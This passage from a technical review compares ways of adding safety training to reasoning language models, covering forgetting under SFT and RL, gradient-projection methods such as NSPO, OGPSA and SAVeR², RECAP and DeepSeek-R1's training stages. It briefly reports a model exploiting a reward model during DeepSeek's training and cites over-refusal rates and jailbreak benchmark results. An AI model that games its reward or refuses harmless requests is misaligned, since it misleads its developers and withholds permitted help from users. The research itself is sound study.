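They argue that SFT made the model explore too few solutions to mathematics problems and so degraded its reasoning. Their own scores contradict this, because accuracy on AIME24 rose slightly after SFT even though entropy fell, and the original model had the highest entropy and the lowest accuracy. Three models are too few to establish a relationship between entropy and accuracy. The versions trained on SafeChain and R2D-R1 would have been a better test because they lost accuracy, but the paper does not report their entropy.

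The lower entropy on harmful requests is also hard to interpret, because a model has low entropy at these words whether it is certain to refuse or certain to comply. The probability of a refusal at the same points would be more informative.

### Why a model's own samples keep it close to its starting point

Another explanation is that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, as Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry ones. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new-task performance and retention of old abilities. As performance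 on the new task improved, scores on old abilities such as general knowledge and coding barely changed under RL but fell under SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

Refusal illustrates why this might happen. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 60% of the time, refuses with an explanation 30% of the time and refuses curtly 10% of the time. If training keeps only the refusals the model writes itself, the target is 75% explained refusals and 25% curt ones. The KL divergence from this target to the original model is −log 0.4, or about 0.92, the smallest value for any target without compliance. For SFT on curt refusals alone, the divergence is −log 0.1, or about 2.30. The two targets are equally safe, but the second requires a larger change.

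RL repeats this process, sampling from the current model each time and shifting it toward the rewarded samples. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this converges to the perfect solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, under conditions that include a reward of 0 or 1 and a convex family of models. Neural networks generally do not form a convex family, so the proof suggests that RL tends toward this solution in practice but does not guarantee it.

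One experiment tested whether RL forgets less because it uses the model's own samples or because it also learns from incorrect responses. It included a form of RL that learned only from correct responses, and SimPO, an offline method that also used incorrect responses from another model. On the chemistry task, the RL variant behaved like full RL and SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so the source of the samples mattered more than the incorrect responses.

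*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the benefit to training on a model's own samples rather than to the details of the RL algorithm. In its experiments, SFT on responses sampled once from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but sampling new responses at the start of each epoch reduced it. *ThinkSafe* sampled only once, yet its models lost little reasoning ability, possibly because it used LoRA. On Qwen3-0.6B, it took about a seventh of the time GRPO did, and the resulting model reasoned as well and was safer.

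### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues tested KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting mainly in a small network that classified clothing and classified handwritten digits as odd or even. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so many solutions were equally good. They then trained the network further on digits alone, with about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

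On digits, the divergence from the old model to the new one accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with at most 58% for changes in the weights and at most 55% for changes in internal activity. SFT on labels chosen to minimize this divergence caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. The distribution a model learns therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm. In the language models, the divergence accounted for only 71% of the variation, so other causes may also contribute.

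Refusal training is a problem for this predictor because KL divergence keeps growing as a once-common response becomes rarer. If the original model complies with 60% of harmful requests, reducing this to 1% produces a divergence of at least 2.1, and reducing it to 0.1% produces at least 3.5. The further reduction need not degrade reasoning any more. In safety training, KL divergence is therefore most useful for comparing equally safe models.

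Harmful requests also look nothing like algebra problems. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that divergence on a new task predicts forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar. They prove a bound that uses the average divergence per token on the old task, $\bar D_{old}$:

$$|\text{change in old reward}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{old}}$$

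Here $B$ is the range of the reward and $H$ is the maximum response length. The bound is very loose for reasoning models. It guarantees a change of at most 5 points on solutions of up to 10,000 tokens only if the divergence is below 0.0000005 per token.

Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen3 vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on five tasks in turn. Average accuracy on these tasks fell from 62.8% right after training on each one to 40.3% at the end of the sequence with SFT, and from 59.3% to 48.5% with GRPO. The average on 11 benchmarks of earlier abilities fell from 59.5% to 44.9% with SFT and to 53.1% with GRPO. GRPO caused less forgetting than SFT, but still a lot. Adding a KL penalty on the current task did not consistently improve final accuracy across three model sizes. By contrast, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting with RL when robot-control models learn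 tasks in turn, but large losses with SFT.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that their RL model kept more old abilities than their SFT model despite diverging further from the original model. This suggests that a model's outputs can change considerably without a matching loss of ability. The result seems to contradict the KL explanation, but it does not directly test that explanation's prediction, because they measured divergence on old tasks rather than the new one and started RL from the SFT model.

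### Own samples or a lower learning rate?

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They varied the source of the samples while keeping the rest of the training the same. They trained small Llama models to match the token probabilities of larger ones, on text written by either the small model or the large one. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11 to 14 points whichever model had written the text. Under one of the two loss functions they tested, the small models learned the new tasks just as well at the lower rate.

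This result does not refute the theory behind *RL's Razor*, because both runs trained the model to match the same teacher's probabilities, whereas RL has no outside teacher and can settle on a solution near the starting model. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) makes a related point about models that learn from a specially prompted copy of themselves. If that teacher's preferences differ from the model's own, the model drifts further than it needs to, even when it trains on its own samples. The experiment shows that training a model on its own text is not enough to protect it, and that a high learning rate can do more damage than training text from the wrong source.

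In safety training, the source of the samples did seem to matter. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models write new responses throughout training and learn from a frozen copy of themselves that was given extra safety instructions. On matched data, with all weights trainable, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than learning from responses collected in advance. The advantage was largest in the smallest models, at 8.9 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 5.5 for Qwen3-0.6B. The training mostly changed tokens near the start of a response, the part that determines whether the model complies.

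### When plain RL lowers reasoning scores

RL can also do worse than SFT. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, compared GRPO with SFT on STAR-1. The safety error combines harmful responses and over-refusal as in *ThinkSafe*, so lower is better:

| Model | Reasoning: before | STAR-1 | GRPO | Safety error: before | STAR-1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
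| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 74.6 | 75.7 | 22.6 | 20.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 19.6 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | 69.2 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 43.7 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B | 67.7 | 64.5 | 63.3 | 39.1 | 13.6 | 16.1 |

GRPO reduced reasoning more than SFT did in both DeepSeek models. It also improved safety much more in the 7-billion-parameter model, but the 8-billion-parameter model ended up worse on both measures and refused 25.6% of harmless prompts. The comparison is less controlled than Jia and colleagues', because GRPO used the prompts from *ThinkSafe*. The STAR-1 scores for Qwen3-4B also match *ThinkSafe*'s to two decimal places, so SFT probably had the protection of LoRA. Sun and colleagues likewise found reasoning losses under plain RL when they tested SAVeR².

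Part of GRPO's trouble is a lack of contrast. If a model responds safely with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ responses includes both safe and unsafe ones is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If each response has a 5% chance of being safe, a group of eight has only a 34% chance of containing at least one safe response. In Chen and colleagues' runs, half of the groups were entirely unsafe. Many RL setups also add an entropy bonus, which can make the unsafe responses more varied when there is no safety signal.

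The paper's own method, Beacon, adds to RL both SFT on safe responses to harmful prompts and a KL penalty on harmless prompts only. Of the RL versions compared, it preserved reasoning best, raising the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning average to 67.9% and lowering its safety error to 6.3%. In a test on Qwen3-8B, removing the KL penalty lowered reasoning from 80.6% to 79.9% and raised over-refusal from 1.2% to 6.6%.

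### Training models to recover from bad reasoning

In ordinary RL, a model mostly practices continuing its own thoughts, so it may never learn to abandon a bad one. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters. When a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's chain of thought started with 200 words from a less safe model, the DeepSeek model's share of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 72% to 35%.

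RECAP starts some training responses with about 500 words of flawed reasoning, which favors complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The model earns a high reward only if it departs from this reasoning. RECAP does not train the model on the inserted words, so the model practices responding to unfamiliar text without learning to produce it.

The training data had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and 3,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, Peng and colleagues used the same data for SFT and for DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups without useful contrast. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, in percent:

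| Training | StrongREJECT, safe | WildJailbreak, safe | XSTest, helpful | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 57.8 | 24.4 | 90.4 | 81.0 | 90.3 | 70.0 |
| SFT | 73.5 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 81.9 | 91.3 | 63.3 |
| DAPO | 96.8 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 93.7 | 66.7 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 | 83.6 | 93.7 | 70.0 |

RECAP made the model safer than DAPO did, without making it less helpful on harmless requests. Its advantage in mathematics is small, since one AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 points. All three methods raised the MATH500 and GSM8K scores, most likely because the training data included mathematics problems.

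As more of the safety prompts included a flawed thought, safety first rose and then fell. Including one in half of them gave the best balance of safety and helpfulness. When every safety prompt included one, the model did not learn to begin a safe thought on its own. Adding safe thoughts instead worked worse than adding no thoughts, probably because the model could earn the reward just by continuing them.

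## Projecting safety updates away from reasoning

Mixing mathematics problems into safety training, as RECAP did, is one way to protect reasoning. Another is gradient projection, which removes the part of each safety update that would disturb an ability the developer wants to keep. Three recent methods take this approach, but they protect different things:

| Method | What a safety update must not do | Models trained |
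|---|---|---|
| NSPO | Change any layer's outputs on general text | Two 7–8B chat models |
| OGPSA | Change the loss on small general datasets, to first order | Chat models from 0.5B to 8B |
| SAVeR² | Raise the loss on reasoning problems, to first order | Reasoning models from 1.5B to 671B |

Only the SAVeR² experiments used reasoning models, and they provide little evidence that projection itself preserves reasoning.

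### How GRPO works

NSPO and SAVeR² both build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to each prompt, and a grader gives response $i$ a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one of four responses earns 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. GRPO then maximizes

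$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{it}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{it},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

where $\rho_{it}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The clipping works as in PPO, and the last term is the usual KL penalty.

### NSPO and the outputs of each layer

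Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. They run the original model on general text and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $K$. If safety training changes the weights by $\Delta$, the outputs become

$$(W+\Delta)K = WK + \Delta K$$

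so the layer treats this text as before whenever $\Delta K = 0$. NSPO restricts training to such changes, which make up the null space of $K$:

1. Collect the inputs from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code.
2. Compute $KK^\top$. It has the same null space as $K$ but is much smaller, because $K$ has a column for every token.
3. Keep the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$ whose eigenvalues are below 0.0005, as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$.
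4. At each RL step, multiply the safety gradient by $\hat U\hat U^\top$ before updating the weights.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and general text activates only the first. If one row of the safety gradient is (3, 4), projection changes it to (0, 4). Training then leaves the layer's response to the first input unchanged but can still alter its response to the second, which harmful requests may activate.

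This protection holds even for large steps. If $\Delta K$ is exactly zero in every layer, and training changes nothing else, each layer passes the same values to the next and the model's predictions on the reference text do not change. In practice the protection is approximate because eigenvalues are rarely zero. Changing the weights along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ alters the outputs by a total squared amount proportional to $\lambda$, so the cutoff keeps the change in outputs small.

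Niu and colleagues trained two chat models on about 11,000 prompts, with rewards from the safety classifier Llama Guard. All figures are percentages:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | LiveCodeBench | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 81.7 | 74.8 | 24.1 | 13.8 | 41.9 |
| After NSPO | 82.0 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 75.4 | 27.6 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 34.2 |
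| After NSPO | 76.4 | 27.1 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 16.8 |

Safety training could have badly hurt Qwen's math reasoning in this comparison. W-DOOR, a rival to NSPO, made the model about as safe as NSPO did but halved its MATH score to 37.2%. BFPO, which trains on a mixture of safety and general data, kept the score at 74.6% but left the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench at 11.3%. None of the safety tests included harmless requests, so some of NSPO's safety gain could come from over-refusal.

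NSPO also drops GRPO's KL penalty, on the grounds that the penalty pulls the model back toward its less safe starting point. In a comparison on the same data, GRPO without the penalty made the model safe but reduced its general ability. Adding the penalty preserved that ability but left the model much less safe. This result depends on the penalty's strength, which the paper gives as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. Testing several strengths would have shown whether projection offers a better trade-off between safety and ability.

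### OGPSA and general-task gradients

Sun, Zhang and colleagues protect the loss on general tasks instead of the layers' outputs. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), adapts an older technique that stores gradient directions from every earlier task. As *FOGO* (2026) points out, that technique becomes too expensive for large models as the tasks accumulate. OGPSA normally stores only two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each from 200 examples:

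1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch from each reference dataset.
2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_m$ by the Gram–Schmidt process, dropping any that nearly duplicate the others.
3. Remove the safety gradient's component along each vector:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \sum_{j=1}^{m}\langle g_s, u_j\rangle\, u_j$$

4. Recompute the vectors every 30 steps in SFT or every 5 steps in DPO.

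The projected step is perpendicular to every reference gradient, so to first order it leaves the reference losses unchanged. Of all directions with this property, the projected step's direction lowers the safety loss fastest, because the component OGPSA removes is perpendicular to all of them.

The researchers trained chat models on 10,000 safety examples. Their comparisons included GPM, an earlier projection method that also works from layer inputs, and replay with 10,000 general chat examples. These are the results for SFT on Qwen2.5-7B:

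| Training | SimpleQA (facts) | GPQA (science) | IFEval (instructions) | StrongReject (jailbreaks resisted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.3 | 34.2 | 64.3 | 44.8 |
| SFT | 0.8 | 34.2 | 57.3 | 90.5 |
| SFT with GPM | 1.1 | 33.2 | 61.9 | 86.7 |
| SFT with replay | 3.5 | 23.6 | 53.4 | 70.4 |
| SFT with OGPSA | 3.6 | 34.7 | 63.0 | 87.4 |

OGPSA recovered most of the loss in instruction following and all of the loss on SimpleQA, but its resistance to jailbreaks was slightly weaker. Plain SFT had not lowered the science score, so projection had no loss to prevent on that test. OGPSA scored slightly higher than plain SFT in mathematics, with 90.8% against 89.6% on GSM8K and 9.2% against 8.8% on AIME24. The AIME24 gap is about a tenth of a problem. The paper does not give the original model's mathematics scores, so it is unclear whether safety training had lowered them.

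The paper's summary figure exaggerates the benefit. It is the average relative change on ten benchmarks, which OGPSA raises from 33.9% to 39.1%. On SimpleQA, a fall from 3.33% to 0.79% counts as a 76% loss. Reversing that loss adds about 8.5 points to the average, which is more than OGPSA's advantage, so plain SFT would have the higher average if SimpleQA were excluded.

### SAVeR² and one-sided projection

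OGPSA removes the overlap between safety and general gradients even when that overlap is helpful. If the safety gradient is (1, 2) and the general gradient is (1, 0), a plain safety step would improve both, but OGPSA reduces it to (0, 2). Sun, Liu and colleagues designed SAVeR² to intervene only when the gradients conflict. It looks for the smallest change to the safety gradient that prevents first-order harm:

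$$\min_{\tilde g_s}\; \|\tilde g_s - g_s\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle \tilde g_s, g_r\rangle \ge 0$$

The solution has the form $\tilde g_s = g_s + \lambda g_r$. Without a conflict, the original gradient already satisfies the constraint, so $\lambda$ is zero. With a conflict, the best choice makes the inner product exactly zero, which gives

$$\lambda = -\frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}$$

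For the earlier safety gradient of (−1, 2) and reasoning gradient of (1, 0), $\lambda$ is 1 and the projected gradient is (0, 2). PCGrad would make the same correction but would also change the reasoning gradient.

SAVeR² then adds the reasoning gradient with a fixed weight $\beta_1$, so the complete update direction is

$$\tilde g_s + \beta_1 g_r = g_s + (\beta_1 + \lambda)\,g_r$$

The right-hand side is ordinary replay, with more weight on reasoning whenever the gradients conflict. In the example, ordinary replay with any fixed weight of at least 1 would also avoid first-order harm. Projection therefore sets the replay weight automatically, and developers should compare it with replay at several fixed weights. The pseudocode for SAVeR² leaves out the $\beta_1 g_r$ term, although the main text includes it. Without that term, reasoning data would affect the model's weights only on steps where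 the gradients conflict.

OGPSA is also more similar to replay than it appears, because it removes the component along a reference gradient by adding or subtracting a multiple of that gradient. Where safety training would help the general task, OGPSA in effect trains slightly against that task.

Replay proportions vary widely. The OGPSA comparison used one general example for each safety example. *FalseReject* (2025) used nine, and for reasoning models it took them from OpenThoughts, a collection of 114,000 examples with chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. A weak result from replaying general chat data at one ratio is little evidence of how well replaying reasoning problems would work.

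### Why a first-order guarantee can fail

The guarantees behind OGPSA and SAVeR² hold only for extremely small steps. In a real training step, curvature can raise the reasoning loss even after projection has removed the conflict. In the earlier example, with curvature 10 and step size 0.1, the projected update (0, 2) still raises the reasoning loss by 0.2. The unprojected update would raise it by 0.3, so projection prevents only a third of the increase.

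Sun, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this second-order effect. Let $d_t$ be the complete update direction at step $t$, and suppose the curvature never exceeds $L$. They prove that the total safety tax after $T$ steps is at most

$$\tfrac12 L\,\big(\eta_0^2\|d_0\|^2 + \eta_1^2\|d_1\|^2 + \dots + \eta_{T-1}^2\|d_{T-1}\|^2\big)$$

This bound is positive and grows with every step, so it does not support the paper's claim that projection effectively eliminates the tax. It also explains why a low learning rate helps, since halving the step size quarters each term.

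The reasoning gradient also has to be up to date. Suppose the reasoning loss is $w_1 + 5w_2^2$, both weights start at zero and the safety gradient stays at (−1, 2). Two projected steps of size 0.05 that both use the original reasoning gradient raise the reasoning loss by 0.2, the same as one step of 0.1. Recomputing the reasoning gradient between the steps limits the rise to about 0.05, but the safety loss then falls by 0.225 instead of 0.4.

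OGPSA's results fit this example. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues computed the reference gradients only once, at the start of SFT, the model scored 1.0% on SimpleQA and 58.0% on IFEval, hardly better than with no projection.

Momentum can cause a similar problem. Adam updates the weights using a running average of past gradients, and *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that projecting only the newest gradient leaves any harmful component already in that average. A fixed projection, like NSPO's, keeps such components out of the average from the start. But *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026), which also uses a fixed projection within each task, does not claim exact preservation, because Adam rescales each coordinate and takes finite steps. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that agents learning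 a series of games forgot earlier ones when Adam received projected gradients, so it projects Adam's output instead. According to their published descriptions, NSPO, OGPSA and SAVeR² all project the gradient.

Another limitation of SAVeR² comes from GRPO, which gives the weakest protection to the problems a model solves most reliably, at least until the model starts getting them wrong. If all four responses to a reasoning problem are correct, their advantages are zero and the problem contributes almost nothing to the reasoning gradient. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will produce four correct responses 66% of the time.

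### What the reference data leave unprotected

Projection protects only the abilities represented in the reference data. In the OGPSA experiments, the model scored 1.2% on SimpleQA after SFT with only helpfulness data as the reference, and 3.7% with only truthfulness data. Sun, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reference data should match the abilities a developer wants to keep.

One of their results complicates this advice. With 200 GSM8K problems as the only reference data, the SimpleQA score still recovered to 3.4%, although school mathematics has little to do with obscure facts. The scores on AIME24 and AIME25 also rose, but by less than one problem each. Perhaps safety training had made the model reluctant to commit to an answer, and both the mathematics and truthfulness examples counteracted this. Checking how often the model declined to answer SimpleQA questions would test that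 explanation.

For NSPO, the subject of the reference data hardly mattered. Qwen scored 74.9% on MATH with code as the only reference data, 75.1% with mathematics and 75.5% with common-sense questions. Niu and colleagues recommend a mixture, but the differences are too small to support any ranking. GRPO without projection or a KL penalty did lose general ability, so there was a loss for the projection to prevent. The choice of subject probably made little difference because text on different subjects produces overlapping inputs inside the network.

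Short reference texts are less certain to protect a reasoning model, whose chains of thought contain false starts and corrections that ordinary solutions lack. Adding the model's own chains of thought to the reference data would help, but would leave fewer directions for safety updates. A layer with 4,096 inputs has at most 4,096 independent directions, and a single chain of 10,000 tokens could span all of them. The exact null space would then be empty, and NSPO would depend entirely on its cutoff. Niu and colleagues report a similar trade-off in their chat models, where more reference examples preserved general ability better but weakened safety.

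From a pool of reasoning problems, SAVeR² keeps only those whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient, so that projection removes less of the safety signal. Suppose one problem has the gradient (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and the safety gradient is (−1, 2). SAVeR² would keep the second problem, find no conflict and leave the safety gradient unchanged. A safety step of size 0.1 would then raise the loss on the first problem by 0.1. The guarantee covers only the average of the problems that SAVeR² keeps, which are the ones that need the least protection.

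### SAVeR² on the 7-billion-parameter model

Sun, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100 safety examples before RL. They then chose moderately difficult prompts and ran GRPO on a mixture of safety and reasoning data. For safety prompts, GPT-4o graded whether the chain of thought assessed the risk, whether the response was harmless, whether the chain of thought and answer agreed, and whether the answer was useful. They trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on 2,000 examples at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

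The plain GRPO baseline used a single reward for whether a response was safe. The table gives percentages:

| DeepSeek distilled 7B | AIME24 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | MMLU | General average | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 56.7 | 92.8 | 39.8 | 89.6 | 48.6 | 65.5 | 44.0 |
| GRPO | 53.3 | 91.8 | 34.9 | 84.8 | 43.9 | 61.8 | 78.7 |
| SAVeR² | 56.7 | 93.1 | 33.7 | 90.2 | 50.4 | 64.8 | 92.8 |

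SAVeR² made the model much safer than plain GRPO did and kept most of the original model's average score on general benchmarks. Its lead over plain GRPO in that average came mainly from MMLU and HumanEval, which tests writing short programs. On LiveCodeBench, which uses harder contest problems, it scored slightly below plain GRPO and 6 points below the original model. The LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a set of 166 problems, of which the original model would have solved 66, the GRPO model 58 and the SAVeR² model 56.

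The two trained models differ in their rewards and much else besides projection. An ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of SAVeR² at a time, gives a more direct comparison:

| Version | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench problems solved | Safety of reasoning (BSA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAVeR² | 93.1 | 33.7 | 56 | 78.0 |
| Without projection | 90.6 | 32.5 | 54 | 68.7 |
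| Without reasoning data | 90.6 | 30.1 | 50 | 61.9 |
| Without the reward for assessing risk | 92.2 | 34.9 | 58 | 52.1 |

Projection gained 1.2 points on LiveCodeBench, which is two problems. Removing one of the safety rewards also gained two problems, so a difference this small could easily be noise. Mixing in reasoning data made a difference of six problems. The paper does not say whether the run without mixing still used reasoning data for projection. If it did not, mixing alone accounts for four of the six problems and projection for the other two.

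The MATH-500 result is more favourable to projection, a gain of about 2.5 points, or 12 problems. But the published score for full SAVeR² is 93.06%, which a single run on 500 problems cannot produce because each problem is worth 0.2 points. It may be an average over several runs or a misprint. Projection also appeared to raise the BSA score by 9 points, which is odd for a step that can only remove part of the safety signal. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of both gains.

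The published reasoning scores probably come from a version that refused many harmless requests. The safety scores in the ablation match those of a model trained without harmless prompts. That model refused 47.7% of harmless requests in three tests, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless prompts to training reduced the refusal rate to 22.3%, but the paper does not give mathematics or coding scores for that version.

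SAVeR² did better at two other sizes. The general average rose from 45.9% to 47.4% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 73.4% to 73.8% in the 14-billion-parameter model, while plain GRPO lowered both averages by 1 to 2 points. The researchers also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, and they did not report its scores in mathematics or coding.

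Zhang and colleagues tested the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of LiveCodeBench problems, 166, from the same months. It solved 33.1% before safety training and 36.1% after ordinary SFT on refusals with brief thoughts, without projection or replay of reasoning problems. Before safety training, the model therefore solved about 55 problems in their test, compared with 66 in the test by Sun, Liu and colleagues. That difference of 11 problems is larger than the ten-problem drop after SAVeR².

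## DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's deliberative alignment

Nearly all the experiments so far added safety training to a reasoning model that someone else had finished. DeepSeek and OpenAI trained their own models for safety during development. DeepSeek's published scores in mathematics and code did not drop over the stage that included safety training, but its scores on Chinese factual questions did, which DeepSeek at first blamed on refusals. OpenAI's summary of its method, deliberative alignment, reports better safety but does not compare reasoning before and after.

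### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes four stages, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters:

1. SFT on a few thousand readable chains of thought produced a model called Dev1.
2. RL with GRPO produced Dev2. Programs checked whether answers were correct, followed the required format and kept to one language.
3. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it on about 800,000 examples, which produced Dev3. About 600,000 were reasoning examples generated with Dev2, and the rest covered writing, factual questions and other tasks.
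4. A final stage of RL turned Dev3 into R1. It combined the checkable rewards with scores from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

DeepSeek also trained a separate model, R1-Zero, with RL alone.

Harmlessness was a small part of this training. The supplement to the paper's *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists 12,000 harmlessness prompts among roughly 166,000 RL prompts, or about 7%. The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the general prompts and the reward models only in the last 400.

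DeepSeek kept this part short because a model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Alignment training had weakened the model's reasoning, though the reward was for helpfulness, not safety. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since R1's release, similarly argues that preference rewards become feasible only after the earlier stages have established reasoning skills, which are fragile at first.

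### Scores at each stage

The revised version of the paper gives scores for every stage. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
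| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (response quality) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| SimpleQA (facts, English) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

Between Dev3 and R1, every score in mathematics, science and code went up, though some of the gains were tiny (the one on AIME is half a problem). AlpacaEval rose by 25 points over the same stage, so the model's behaviour had clearly changed a good deal. The only benchmark scores in the paper that fell were MMLU and a corrected version of it, by 0.2 points each, and Chinese SimpleQA, by 3.2.

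These scores still don't isolate the effect of safety training, because the final stage also trained the model on reasoning. DeepSeek gives no scores for step 1,300, just before it added the harmlessness prompts. If the first 1,300 steps had raised AIME accuracy by 4 points and the last 400 had lowered it by 2.3, the published figures would be the same.

R1-Zero's higher scores could also be mistaken for evidence of an alignment tax. It had no preference or safety training, and it beat R1 by 9 points on CNMO and 4 on GPQA. But Dev3 already trailed R1-Zero by 11 and 5 points before the harmlessness rewards began. R1 was also trained on a separate branch, so it did not start from R1-Zero's scores.

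DeepSeek ran a controlled comparison for a different reward, which encouraged the model to keep to one language. It trained a distilled model with 7 billion parameters by RL, with and without this reward. The reward made the output more readable and left the mathematics score about the same, but slightly lowered the coding score. DeepSeek accepted the lower score because people prefer readable text. A similar comparison with and without the harmlessness reward would have measured the safety tax directly.

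### The drop on Chinese SimpleQA

The first version of the paper, from January 2025, reported that R1 scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 68.0%. It attributed the gap mainly to R1's tendency to refuse some questions after safety RL, and said R1 could score over 70% without that training. The discussion of the main results in the *Nature* supplement omits this explanation.

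The scores by stage fit the refusal explanation fairly well. Chinese SimpleQA fell in the final stage, but the English version rose by 5.2 points and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, rose by 5.4. A general loss of factual knowledge or of Chinese would probably have lowered those scores too. A small share of refusals would be enough to produce the drop. If R1 refused questions it could and couldn't answer equally often, refusing about 5% of them would lower its Chinese SimpleQA score from 66.9% to 63.7%. If the score started at 70%, R1 would have to refuse about 9%.

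However, none of the published stages reached 70%, so that figure must come from another run or an estimate. DeepSeek's tables also list only the share of correct answers, so they don't separate refusals from errors. Even if the explanation is right, R1 became less willing to answer questions about facts, which is an alignment tax but not evidence of worse reasoning.

### How safe R1 became

A small loss of reasoning is less impressive if the model also learned little about safety. DeepSeek tested several models on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harm and ethics, half in Chinese and half in English, and then added jailbreak instructions to questions from the same set. GPT-4o judged each response as safe, unsafe or a bare rejection. These are the percentages of unsafe and rejected responses:

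| Model | Unsafe | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Rejected | Rejected, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
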